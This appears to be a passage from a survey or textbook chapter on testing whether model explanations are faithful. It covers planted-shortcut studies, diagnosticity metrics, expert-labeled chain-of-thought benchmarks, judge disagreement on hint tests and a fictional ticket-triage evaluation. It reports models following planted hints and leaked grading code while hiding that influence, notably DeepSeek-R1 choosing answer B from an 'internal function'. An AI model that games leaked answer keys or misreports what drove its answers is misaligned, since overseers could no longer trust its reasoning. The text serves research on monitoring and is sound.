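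Earlier studies had compared such scores with a stand-in for the true cause, such as the words people thought important or the change in the model's probabilities after a deletion. Their recommendations conflicted. Bastings and colleagues instead created models with a known shortcut, in six steps:

1. Choose a type of shortcut, such as a single token that determines the label.
2. Add artificial examples to a real dataset. Each is a real text with the token inserted and the label set to match the token. Build a test set made up entirely of such examples.
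3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data. Both should do about equally well on ordinary texts.
4. Check that the first model gets nearly all the artificial test items right and that the second does no better than chance.
5. Use each importance method to rank the words in the artificial test items.
6. Compare the top of each ranking with the planted tokens.

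The researchers planted three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, one invented token, "#0" or "#1", determined the label. In another, this token determined the label only if a second token was also present. In the third, both tokens appeared and their order determined the label. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that the model wouldn't treat every text with a strange token as a special case.

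The fourth step is the most important, because planting a cue doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. The study covered BERT and an older type of network, trained on two sets of film reviews and one of toxic comments. Models trained on the mixed data got at least 99.7% of the artificial items right in every test, while those trained on the original data got 50%. The planted token determines the label regardless of the review's content, so in the balanced film data, the text and the token indicate different labels about half the time. A model that is almost always right must be following the token in those cases too. The models trained on the mixed data could still do the real task, since their accuracy on ordinary texts fell by no more than 0.6 points on average.

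Two metrics compare each ranking with the planted tokens:

precision at k = planted tokens among the k highest-ranked words ÷ k, where k is the number of planted tokens

mean rank = the average position of the lowest-ranked planted token

Suppose a shortcut depends on both "#0" and "#1", and a method ranks them first and seventh among the words in a complaint about a lamp. The method's precision at 2 is 0.5 and its rank is 7, so a developer would have to read the top seven words to see the whole shortcut.

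Some of the most popular versions of these methods did badly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that others had dismissed as too simplistic worked very well for BERT. Small technical choices, such as how to combine a word's numbers into one score, could also change the results considerably. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models only classified texts and wrote no explanations. Bastings and colleagues also limited the study to shortcuts made of particular words. Few people could recognize a rule such as word overlap between two sentences from a few highlighted words, even correct ones.

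### Causal diagnosticity

To check a metric for written explanations, researchers need both a faithful and an unfaithful explanation of the same answer. The unfaithful one can't be random text, because any sensible metric would give it a low score. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) solve this problem in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* by giving two copies of a model different reasons for the same answer.

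In one example, the question is "Is Rihanna a singer?" The experimenters edit one copy of the model to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer no. The explanation that she is a researcher is faithful only to the first copy, and the explanation that she is a lawyer is faithful only to the second. The explanations are equally fluent and false, so a metric can't separate them by style or accuracy.

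The tester then takes the first copy and calculates the metric for both explanations. A good metric should give the researcher explanation a higher score. Diagnosticity is how often this happens over many such pairs, with ties counting as half:

diagnosticity = (pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher + 0.5 × ties) ÷ all pairs

With 60 correct rankings, 20 ties and 20 wrong rankings, diagnosticity is 0.70. Random scores would give 0.50.

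Zaman and Srivastava built three other tasks on the same principle. In one, a model counts the fruits among "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit". The answer is two, and it stays two if an edit turns the countertop into a fruit and the grape into furniture. The hardest task needs several facts. In one example, both copies conclude that Baldwin doesn't have more children than Eastwood, who has seven, but one copy gives Baldwin three children and the other gives him four. The remaining task uses analogies between countries and cities.

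Most of the metrics were Lanham and colleagues' tests of damaged reasoning, which the researchers turned into continuous scores by measuring how far the model's probability for its answer falls after the damage. For paraphrasing, a smaller fall counts as more faithful. They also tested simulatability, which is whether an explanation helps a second model predict the answer, and CC-SHAP, which compares the input words that contributed to the answer with those that contributed to the explanation. The table leaves out the analogies, where the edits often failed:

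| Metric | Fact check, Qwen / Gemma | Counting, Qwen / Gemma | Several facts, Qwen / Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.63 / 0.84 | 0.68 / 0.59 |
| Early answering | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.57 / 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.44 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.53 / 0.43 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.40 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.45 / 0.53 |
| CC-SHAP (chain of thought) | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.49 |
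| Simulatability | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.51 |

The filler tokens metric did best overall and was the only one to beat chance significantly on every task with both models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Most of the other metrics were close to chance on the harder tasks.

The framework can check only metrics that can score a supplied explanation, one item at a time. This excludes tests that edit the question and ask for a new explanation, such as the hint test and its acknowledgment rate, as well as metrics that need statistics from a whole dataset.

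### Ties and failed edits

An early preprint of the paper was much more pessimistic, concluding that every metric tested often failed to beat chance. It counted ties as losses, which especially lowered the scores of metrics that give only a yes or a no. For example, if the model still answers no to the Rihanna question after dots replace either explanation, both explanations count as unfaithful under the original filler test, and the pair is a tie.

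In the preprint, Zaman and Srivastava gave this yes-or-no version a diagnosticity of 0.008 on fact checking with Qwen, compared with 0.824 for the continuous version. The published figures are 0.500 and 0.828. If the preprint and the published paper used the same pairs, about 98% of them must have been ties. The yes-or-no version would then have scored low in the preprint because it rarely scored one explanation above the other, not because it favored the wrong one. The old rule also made the chance level wrong for such metrics. A metric that said yes or no at random would tie on half the pairs and win a quarter, for a score of 0.25 rather than 0.50.

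The rule for ties doesn't explain all the changes. Continuous scores rarely tie, yet the continuous filler score for Gemma on fact checking rose from 0.280 in the preprint to 0.893 in the published version. According to the published paper, results depend heavily on whether a metric counts a rise in the model's confidence after the damage, as well as a fall, as a sign of faithfulness. Such a choice can evidently determine whether a metric looks useless or good.

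The method also assumes that each edit works. Zaman and Srivastava mostly edit the models by adding the new fact to the prompt with an instruction to use it. A model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France may keep using that fact even when the prompt gives the capital as Lyon. To check the edits, they measure whether the edited model assigns a higher probability to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. It does for nearly all the fact-checking pairs but for fewer than half the analogies.

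When an edit fails, the labels for that pair may be reversed. If 60% of pairs had reversed labels, a perfect metric would score 0.40 and a metric that was always wrong would score 0.60. CC-SHAP scored 0.94 on the analogies with Gemma and 0.32 with Qwen, but neither figure is informative. The researchers describe the analogy results as unreliable.

They also tried editing the model's weights instead of its prompt, for every task except the one that needs several facts. With Qwen, this worked much worse for fact checking but better for counting and analogies. Filler tokens then scored 0.77 on analogies but 0.50 on counting, which is chance. So filler tokens partly lose their lead, even on a task where weight editing worked better. Their score also varied between versions of a model. On fact checking, they scored 0.83 with the main Qwen2.5-7B model but 0.58 with its instruction-tuned version,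 and larger versions showed no consistent trend.

### What a high diagnosticity score rewards

In the main experiments, the experimenters wrote the explanations to mention the edited fact. When the models wrote their own, filler tokens scored between 0.49 and 0.53 on the four tasks. Paraphrasing now did best, with 0.67 on the questions that need several facts. But many of the models' explanations didn't mention the edit, so it's unclear which should count as faithful.

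There is also a simpler reason to be cautious about filler tokens. Suppose the first copy's probability of answering no is 0.95 after the researcher explanation, 0.90 after the lawyer explanation and 0.70 after a single row of dots (the numbers are invented):

score for the researcher explanation = 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25

score for the lawyer explanation = 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20

The 0.70 appears in both scores, so the comparison depends only on which explanation leaves the model more confident. With the new fact in the prompt, that will usually be the explanation that agrees with that fact. The main experiments used a row of dots for each character, so the two replacements could differ in length. Switching to a single row generally improved diagnosticity or left it about the same.

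The check on the edits supports this concern. The edited models assigned a higher probability to the faithful explanation in nearly all the fact-checking pairs, so an explanation's probability, used as a metric, would have a diagnosticity close to 1. It would score higher than every metric in the table, although few researchers would accept it as a measure of faithfulness. The fact-checking task seems to give a high score to any measure of whether an explanation fits the facts the model has been given.

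In practice, misleading explanations often fit those facts. In the shop example, the cue follower relies on the word "refund", but its explanation cites the cracked lamp.

Diagnosticity also measures only how well a metric ranks two explanations of the same answer, whereas a user normally has one explanation and needs to know whether to trust it. Suppose a metric scores faithful explanations 0.30 and unfaithful ones 0.25 on easy questions, and 0.70 and 0.65 on hard ones. It ranks every pair correctly, so its diagnosticity is 1. But a user who trusted only explanations scoring above 0.5 would trust every explanation of a hard question and none of an easy one, and would be right half the time.

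Replacing a single explanation with dots may also make the reasoning look less important than it was, because the model may use the dots for some of the computation that the reasoning provided. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* reports that Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems, answered without written reasoning, rose from 45% to 51% when filler text came before the answer.

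### Whether experts can see faithfulness

Asking people to label explanations avoids the artificial edits. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models, on questions about logic, algebra, biology and common misconceptions. Two experts in language-model reasoning labeled each one separately, discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't settle. Their final agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.81 and 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

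The experts looked for reasoning that appeared to justify an answer already chosen, and for reasoning whose steps didn't really connect with the question or the answer. The most common specific sign was a skipped step, at 24% of the signs recorded, followed by a one-sided selection of reasons, at 20%.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe a model's actual reasoning, so they treat these signs as a practical substitute. That is a large concession, because a skipped step is only a gap in the text. The model may have worked the step out without writing it down, and an explanation with no gaps may be invented. For example, an expert would probably pass Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it carried the 1. High agreement shows that the experts applied the same standard, but they may have been grading plausibility, as Jacovi and Goldberg warned.

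The labels also followed the correctness of the answers quite closely:

| | Labeled faithful | Labeled unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 605 | 185 | 23% |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 | 52% |

The experts didn't treat every wrong answer as unfaithful. But a detector that ignored the reasoning and flagged all the wrong answers would still have an F1 of about 0.52.

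The benchmark tests eleven detectors against these labels. Averaged over the four sets of questions, the F1 scores of seven of them were:

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Language model judging the whole reasoning | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Language model judging each step | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Early answering | 0.45 | 0.37 |
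| Paraphrasing | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Probability of the text (perplexity) | 0.37 | Not tested |
| Random guessing | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that language models used as judges are the best detectors. These judges do reproduce the experts' labels best, but the experts, like the judges, rated the text by a rubric. This puts a test that intervenes on the reasoning at a disadvantage, even if it correctly identifies what caused the answer. If it flagged the explanation about carrying the 1, the benchmark would count that as a false alarm.

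Judges did worse on the two commercial models, which the researchers take as a sign that stronger models write more deceptive explanations. But part of the drop occurred because these models had fewer explanations labeled unfaithful, which makes a high F1 harder to reach. The F1 of random guessing also fell, from 0.40 to 0.25.

The perplexity results are perhaps the clearest sign that the two benchmarks measure different things. Perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability, separated nearly all the edited fact-checking pairs correctly but did no better than chance at matching the experts' labels.

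### Building the cause into the material

A tester can also control how the texts are generated. For the shop, the tester might write rules under which a product fault makes a customer angry, and both the fault and the anger make a refund request more likely. A program would pick values by these rules, and a language model would turn them into a review. To make a counterfactual pair, the tester would change one value, recalculate whatever depends on it and keep every other choice the same. Such a pair is called a structural counterfactual.

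The rules make clear what each pair of reviews should show. Changing the fault would also change the customer's anger, so the difference in the model's answers would include both effects. Setting the refund request directly would leave the fault and the anger unchanged. An ordinary rewrite of a review can mix these two kinds of change without anyone noticing. After measuring each concept's effect on the answers, the tester could check whether a metric ranks the concepts in the same order. However, the language model that writes the reviews could still introduce stray differences in wording, and real customers don't follow such neat rules.

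A metric can also be tested on a task whose final answer shows which intermediate judgments the model made. Suppose a model must assign a number to each of three reviews and multiply the numbers. The first review counts as 2 if the customer is satisfied and 3 if not, the second as 5 or 7, and the third as 11 or 13. An answer of 154 can only be 2 × 7 × 11, so the model must have treated the second customer as dissatisfied and the other two as satisfied, unless an arithmetic error happened to produce 154. If its chain of thought calls the second customer satisfied, it misreports that step, and a good metric should detect the error. The answer still wouldn't show whether the model had reacted to a fault described in the review or to the word "refund", so this kind of task is better for checking reports of steps than for finding shortcuts.

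### From planted shortcuts to natural ones

All the checks with a known cause use shortcuts or reasons that researchers planted, and a metric that finds these may miss the ones that models learn on their own. One reason is that planted cues are much stronger. The tokens in Bastings and colleagues' data gave the right label every time, whereas a natural cue such as "not" in the 2019 argument dataset often points to the wrong option. A metric should easily rank a cue first if that cue decides the answer alone, but it may rank a cue that only influences the answer fifth, behind four words that the model has good reason to use.

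Models also mix natural shortcuts with real skill, which can make it hard to state the true cause of even a single answer. Suppose a model adds up the evidence in a complaint, with 0.4 for the word "refund" (the shortcut), 0.4 for the cracked lamp and 0.3 for the unanswered emails, and answers "dissatisfied" if the total is above 0.5 (the numbers are invented). Removing any one of the three leaves the answer unchanged, yet "refund" supplies more than a third of the evidence and would decide a closer case. Most of these checks rely on a yes-or-no label for whether the model took the shortcut, and neither label fits this answer.

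The commitment tests worked better on models trained to exploit a flaw than on a model without that training that saw a professor's hint. This is some evidence that success on planted shortcuts doesn't carry over to other shortcuts. Researchers planted the hint too, and a cue that a model absorbed from ordinary training data could be even harder to detect.

A metric's failure to detect a planted shortcut is more informative than its success. If it misses a token that determines the label every time, there is little reason to trust it to detect a weaker cue, unless the planted material has distorted its scores in some other way, as strange tokens and truncated sentences can. When Zaman and Srivastava changed the early answering metric so that the shortened explanations were still proper sentences, its scores for the two models moved closer together on every task except the analogies.

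To make planted shortcuts more realistic, an experimenter could replace "#0" with an ordinary word, make it agree with the label in 60, 75, 90 or 100% of the training examples, and report the lowest of these rates at which the metric still works. The fourth step of the protocol would have to change, because a model that partly uses a weak cue won't get every artificial item right. The experimenter could instead use counterfactual pairs to measure how much each trained model relies on the word. A good metric's scores should rise with that reliance.

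The tester would still know what to look for. Precision at k, for example, requires knowing how many tokens were planted. A developer who sees "#0" at the top of a list will also recognize it as an intruder, but "refund" would look like a sensible reason for calling a customer dissatisfied. To address this, one team could plant the shortcuts and another could search for them without knowing what they were or whether a given model had one. The models without a planted shortcut would show how often the searchers raised false alarms, although those models might have picked up natural shortcuts that neither team knew about.

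## Whether results hold across tasks, models and judges

Some of these measurements change considerably when researchers repeat them with different data, judges or metrics. For example, Zaman and Srivastava's diagnosticity scores varied from task to task.

### Out-of-distribution tests and known shortcuts

Researchers often use out-of-distribution tests as a general check for shortcuts, assuming that a model that does well on data from a new source relies less on them. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues tested this assumption in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025), using models that answer a question by copying a phrase from a passage.

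All the models had learned the task from SQuAD, a standard collection of questions. Five were among the most downloaded on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and the researchers trained several more themselves. They ranked the models by accuracy on each of five other datasets, and again by how much they relied on five known shortcuts. One shortcut is to choose a phrase near words that appear in both the passage and the question. Given the sentence "Ruiz, who had trained as a clockmaker in Leeds, repaired the lamp that Okafor broke" and asked who repaired the lamp, a model using this shortcut might answer "Okafor".

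For each shortcut, the researchers divided SQuAD's test questions into those the shortcut can solve and those it can't, then calculated the relative drop in accuracy between the two groups. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order in both rankings − pairs in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs

τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Ten models form 45 pairs, so if two rankings agree on 36 pairs and disagree on 9, τ is 0.60. In the table, a high τ means the more accurate models also tended to rely less on the shortcuts. The last column comes from another experiment, in which the researchers trained one type of model, RoBERTa-Large, on each dataset in turn.

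| Dataset | τ with the ranking by shortcut reliance | Relative drop on SQuAD's shortcuts after training on this dataset |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (ordinary test) | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

(The paper also gives slightly higher values for TriviaQA, 0.87, and AdversarialQA, 0.78.)

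A τ of 0.81 means that the rankings agree on about 90% of pairs, while 0.09 means about 55%, barely better than chance. A developer who compared two models' accuracy on NaturalQuestions would learn almost nothing about which relied more on these shortcuts. The ordinary SQuAD test would be a much better guide, although this may be partly because the researchers also measured shortcut reliance on SQuAD questions.

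Even when τ is high, the top-ranked model may not be the one that relies least on shortcuts, because the rankings agreed more about weak models than strong ones. NewsQA has a τ of 0.75, but Štefánik and colleagues found that choosing the best model on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could mean 23% more reliance on shortcuts. These τ values are also averages, and τ varied widely between shortcuts. For answer length, it was at most 0.29 on any dataset and fell to −0.47 on NaturalQuestions, where the more accurate models tended to rely on that shortcut more.

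An out-of-distribution test can miss a shortcut if the new data contains it too. If the people who wrote both sets of questions tended to reuse words from near the answer, a model that looks for those words will do well on both. In the last column of the table, models trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA relied on SQuAD's shortcuts about five times as much as a model trained on SQuAD itself, so the same shortcuts must also work on those two datasets.

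But shared shortcuts can't be the whole explanation. TriviaQA encourages them about as strongly as SearchQA, yet its ranking is the most informative of all, while SearchQA's is among the least informative. Štefánik and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that format matters too. SearchQA's passages contain markers between sections and NaturalQuestions' contain references, so accuracy on them may partly measure how well a model handles unfamiliar formatting.

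Current chatbots write their own answers instead of copying a phrase, so these correlations may not apply to them. The study also covered only the shortcuts that researchers had already documented for this task. For natural language inference, Štefánik and colleagues found only three documented shortcuts, those in HANS, and considered that too few for a similar comparison.

### Three judges for the same reasoning

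Changing the judge can matter as much as changing the data. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young had three judges label the same 10,276 influenced cases from his hint test:

- A keyword search looked for 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested".
- A combined method used the same search, then asked three language models to vote on the cases where it had found nothing.
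- Claude Sonnet 4 read every case and decided whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer.

The acknowledgment rates were:

| Model | Keyword search | Search plus vote | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the twelve models by the combined method but seventh by Sonnet's labels. OLMo-3.1-32B goes from ninth to third. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.67, but with only twelve models, its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90.

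Part of the difference arises because the vote could add admissions that the keyword search had missed but never remove one it had wrongly counted, so the combined rate couldn't be lower than the keyword search's rate. The voting models were also given only the first 4,000 characters of the reasoning, so they would have missed any admission that came later.

The judges disagreed far more about some hints than others:

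| What the hint claims | Search plus vote | Claude Sonnet 4 | Cases with the same label | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor believes this is the answer | 97.3% | 53.9% | 56.5% | 0.06 |
| The model chose this option earlier | 68.6% | 35.5% | 50.9% | 0.11 |
| Data tags list this as the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% | 70.7% | 0.36 |
| Someone broke into the answer key | 88.4% | 79.4% | 82.3% | 0.35 |
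| The automatic grader expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% | 80.8% | 0.42 |

The table leaves out the keyword search used on its own, because the search's published rates by type of hint average about 82%, which doesn't match its overall rate of 74.4%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the fact that two judges who both usually say yes will often agree by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

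For the professor's hint, the counts were:

| | Sonnet: admission | Sonnet: no admission |
|---|---|---|
| Search plus vote: admission | 1,095 | 883 |
| Search plus vote: no admission | 2 | 54 |

The judges agreed on 1,149 of 2,034 cases, or 0.565. One judge said yes in 1,978 cases and the other in 1,097. If they had labeled cases independently at those rates, their expected agreement would be (1,978 ÷ 2,034) × (1,097 ÷ 2,034) for yes plus (56 ÷ 2,034) × (937 ÷ 2,034) for no, or 0.537. Kappa is therefore (0.565 − 0.537) ÷ (1 − 0.537) = 0.06.

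Kappa is this low because Sonnet applied a much stricter standard than the combined method. Sonnet found admissions in 54% of cases, and the combined method found them in 97%. With rates that far apart, kappa couldn't have been higher than about 0.064 even if the combined method had counted all 1,097 of Sonnet's admissions. It counted 1,095 of them, so the counts don't support the idea that the two judges labeled cases almost at random relative to each other.

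On the hint about the automatic grader, the two judges' acknowledgment rates differ by only 2.9 points, but the judges gave different labels in 543 of 2,829 cases, about 19%. The rates are close because 313 of those disagreements went one way and 230 went the other. Two studies that report similar acknowledgment rates may therefore differ in which explanations were labeled honest.

### Mentioning a hint and depending on it

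Most of the disagreement between the keyword search and Sonnet over the professor's hint comes from reasoning that mentions the professor but presents the answer as the model's own conclusion. Only the keyword search counts this as an admission.

Young considers both readings defensible, and which one to use depends on the purpose. A mention may be enough to alert a human reviewer to a suspicious cue, and by the looser count the reasoning mentions the cue in 97% of these cases. The stricter count is better for judging whether the explanation is honest about what decided the answer. Apart from chance switches, the cue influenced the answer in all of these cases, so a model that claims to have reached its answer by its own analysis is giving a misleading account, even if it mentions the professor.

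Sonnet was sometimes more lenient than the keyword search. One model saw data tags that listed the answer, then wrote that an answer seemed "most consistent with the expected format". Sonnet counted this as an implicit reference to the tags, which seems generous, while the keyword search found no match.

Young had no human labels to show which judge was closer to the truth. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compared judges with people, but on a different task. A jury of three OpenAI models rated another model's analyses of possible security flaws in code as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. A human expert who saw the same material agreed moderately with the study's main human labels (κ = 0.56), but the jury agreed much less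 with both the expert and the main labels (κ of about 0.15 in each case).

The jury also consistently missed incorrect analyses. Across three models, it labeled only 4 of 34 as incorrect. In one that it missed, the model claimed that hidden null characters would make a program reserve too little memory. This was false, because the functions that measured and copied the text would all stop at the same character, but all three judges accepted it. When Li and colleagues required the jury to quote evidence from the code, it became too strict and marked almost no analysis correct. A majority vote evidently can't correct an error that all three judges make, and a stricter instruction may only replace that error with a different one.

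### The DeepSeek-R1 figures

Such figures are hard to reproduce, and Chen and colleagues' 39% acknowledgment rate for DeepSeek-R1 is a particularly clear example. Young's judges gave rates of 74.8% to 94.8% for the same model, though with different prompts and possibly a different version of it. Redwood's replication reused the original six types of hint, but R1 followed wrong hints far less often than Chen and colleagues had reported and, when it did follow them, acknowledged them far more often.

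Redwood couldn't explain why R1 followed fewer hints. To check whether the service running the model was responsible, it repeated some of the questions through a second provider. The results were the same within the margin of error for every type of hint.

The choice of judge explains at least part of the difference in acknowledgment rates. Redwood's main judge was Claude Opus 4.8, a much newer model than any available to Chen and colleagues. When Redwood gave the same transcripts to the older Claude 3 Opus, the rate fell to near the published figure. Redwood had to write its own instructions for the judge because the originals were never public, but it gave both judges the same instructions, so the wording can't explain why they differed.

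One of their disagreements was over a medical question about an 87-year-old woman who understands that she will die without insulin and refuses it. Leaked grading code in the prompt listed the expected answer as B, asking a court to appoint a guardian. R1 argued at length for C, which respects her refusal, but also wrote "since the internal function says 'B', I'll go with that". Its reasoning then returned to C, but it answered B. Opus 4.8 counted this as an admission. Claude 3 Opus didn't, saying that R1 had argued against using the code. The newer judge seems right, since R1 gave no good medical reason for switching to B and had cited the code as a reason to choose it.

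However, the newer judge, Opus 4.8, was not always more lenient. On a question about contract law, R1 wrote that the answer in the data tags confirmed its own analysis. The older judge counted this as an admission, but Opus 4.8 did not. The hint was correct and R1 had got the question wrong without it, so the older judge may well have been more accurate.

Upgrading the judge can make the models it judges appear to have changed. If a laboratory used Claude 3 Opus to judge last year's model and Opus 4.8 to judge this year's, the reported acknowledgment rate could rise even if both models acknowledged hints equally often. The laboratory could check for this by having the new judge score last year's transcripts, if it had kept them.

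### Whether improving one metric improves the others

If two metrics measure the same property, training a model to score better on one should also raise its score on the other. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, tested this with a framework called FaithMATE:

1. A model writes 40 chains of thought for each question.
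2. One metric scores them all.
3. The researchers train the model either to imitate the highest-scoring text or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one.
4. The trained model writes new reasoning, and every metric scores it.

They used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two multiple-choice datasets, OpenBookQA (elementary science) and LogiQA (logic). The metrics included the four ways of damaging a chain of thought (early answering, added mistakes, paraphrasing and filler tokens) and the method that makes a model unlearn the knowledge behind a step.

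Training on one of the damage tests raised the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA. If rises and falls had been equally likely, about 36 scores would have risen in each set. The tests seem to have something in common, but in a third of the comparisons, training a model to look more faithful on one test didn't raise its score on the other. The changes were also small, averaging 0.013 with imitation and 0.020 with preference training across all the metrics.

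The clearest conflict was between the added-mistakes and paraphrasing tests. Training for a better score on added mistakes lowered the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. This makes sense because a model that becomes more sensitive to every edit will do better on the first test and worse on the second. The conflict also varied by dataset, with the paraphrasing score falling in all 6 cases on OpenBookQA but only 2 of 6 on LogiQA.

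Sun and colleagues recommend the unlearning metric as the best training target because gains on it carried over more reliably to other metrics. Training on it improved damage test scores in 36 of 44 comparisons (82%), compared with 67% when they trained on one damage test and measured another. But the 82% excludes Llama-3.1-8B trained by imitation on LogiQA, where all four damage scores fell, while the 67% includes that model and method. Adding the excluded case lowers the 82% to 75%, which leaves a modest advantage in these data. The unlearning metric also takes about 20 minutes per question, compared with 0.04 seconds for early answering.

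A higher score doesn't prove that the model's reasoning has become more faithful. In one example, a model had to choose which of several wheels would stop a car fastest. Before training, it argued for dry brake pads, which weren't an option, and then chose wet ones. After training, it made the same wrong choice but claimed that wet pads grip better because water acts as a bonding agent. Its early-answering score rose from 0.19 to 0.92. The new argument supports the answer, but the model may have learned only to make the two match. In eight other cases, where only the added-mistake score rose sharply, the main change was shorter reasoning.

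Sun and colleagues left out the hint test because its results depend heavily on the judge. Their study therefore doesn't show whether training on any of these metrics would make a model more likely to admit what influenced it, which is the main question for someone looking for shortcuts.

### Raw and summarized reasoning

Comparing old models with new ones is even harder, because many newer models show only a summary of their reasoning. In Redwood's replication, this affected comparisons even among Claude models, because the older ones showed their full reasoning but newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, did not.

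Li and colleagues argue that a summary can remove hesitation, backtracking and self-correction, and can make reasoning appear more coherent than it was. R1's reasoning about the woman refusing insulin, for example, runs to many hundreds of words, almost all about medical ethics, and R1 gives the leaked code as a reason for choosing B in one sentence. A summary could describe the ethical arguments accurately and leave that sentence out.

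Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an old and a new model both admit using a hint in 70% of the cases where it influenced their answer, but the new model's summaries preserve only three out of four admissions. The measured rate would fall from 70% to 52.5%, even though both models admit using the hint equally often. To correct for this, a tester would need to know how many admissions the summaries remove, which Li and colleagues did not measure.

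The loss probably also varies between models. In Young's keyword count, GPT-OSS-120B mentioned hints in nearly all of its full reasoning but in none of its final answers. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned them about as often in its reasoning (95.5%), but also in 72.5% of its final answers. Final answers are not summaries of the reasoning, but these results show that models can differ widely in how often they keep the same information in a shorter text. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) adds that companies process the reasoning they release to varying degrees. Even a difference between two commercial models may therefore come partly from how their reasoning was summarized.

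Comparisons within one model are safer because the same process produces all its summaries. Redwood relied on such a comparison for right and wrong hints. Summaries might still omit passing mentions more often than long discussions, which could widen the gap between right and wrong hints, but the gap also appeared in models that show their full reasoning.

Redwood also found that acknowledgment fell between GPT-5 and the GPT-5.6 models. The judge saw only summaries of the reasoning for both, so a switch from full reasoning to summaries can't explain the drop, but OpenAI may have changed how it writes the summaries. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

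The influence rate depends only on the answers, so a tester can use it to compare how often two generations of a model follow the same hints, even when one shows its full reasoning and the other only a summary.

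## Designing an evaluation: a worked example

Suppose a company supplies card terminals to shops and restaurants. A language model reads each customer support ticket, writes a few sentences of reasoning and labels the ticket "high" or "normal" urgency. Its labels usually match those of experienced staff, and its reasoning reads well. But customers whose terminals have failed often write "urgent", so the model may be relying on that word. The company and its figures are fictional.

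### Stating the claim

The company has to decide whether reacting to "urgent" is a fault at all. The word is some evidence that a problem is pressing, and a company that promised fast replies to anyone who asked would want the model to notice it. This company has a different rule: urgency depends on the harm that a day's delay would cause, however the customer describes it. Under that rule the word is a cue, and the team can write down a claim to test:

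*Adding "urgent" to a ticket changes the model's label from "normal" to "high" more often than a neutral edit does, and the model's reasoning often fails to admit that the word played a part.*

Many published tests are weak at this stage. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability it is meant to measure. Of the benchmark papers, 78.2% defined the ability they meant to measure, but nearly half of the definitions were contested. Only 53.4% gave evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate because when two reviewers coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately.

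The team must also decide which tickets the claim covers. In a report for the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population those questions represent. The two need different estimates of uncertainty. The company cares about future tickets, so it draws a random sample from the past year and treats it as a sample of what customers will send.

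### Choosing tickets and controls

For the conflict items, staff label tickets without seeing the model's answers until they have 200 in each of four groups. The model's accuracy in each group is:

| | Contains "urgent" | Doesn't contain "urgent" |
|---|---|---|
| Delay would do harm | 96% | 81% (conflict) |
| Delay would do little harm | 78% (conflict) | 97% |

Average accuracy is 96.5% where the word agrees with the correct label and 79.5% on the conflict tickets, a relative drop of 18%. The model does worse on both kinds of conflict ticket, so a general preference for one label can't explain the drop. But customers who write "urgent" about a small problem may also use capitals or sound angry, and the model could be reacting to those cues instead.

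Counterfactual pairs remove this doubt. The team takes tickets that don't contain the word and that the model labels "normal", and runs two edited versions of each:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | How do I change the logo on our receipts? |
| Neutral edit | Support request: How do I change the logo on our receipts? |
| Cue | Urgent request: How do I change the logo on our receipts? |

Staff don't need to label these tickets, because under the company's rule neither edit should change the answer, whatever the correct answer is.

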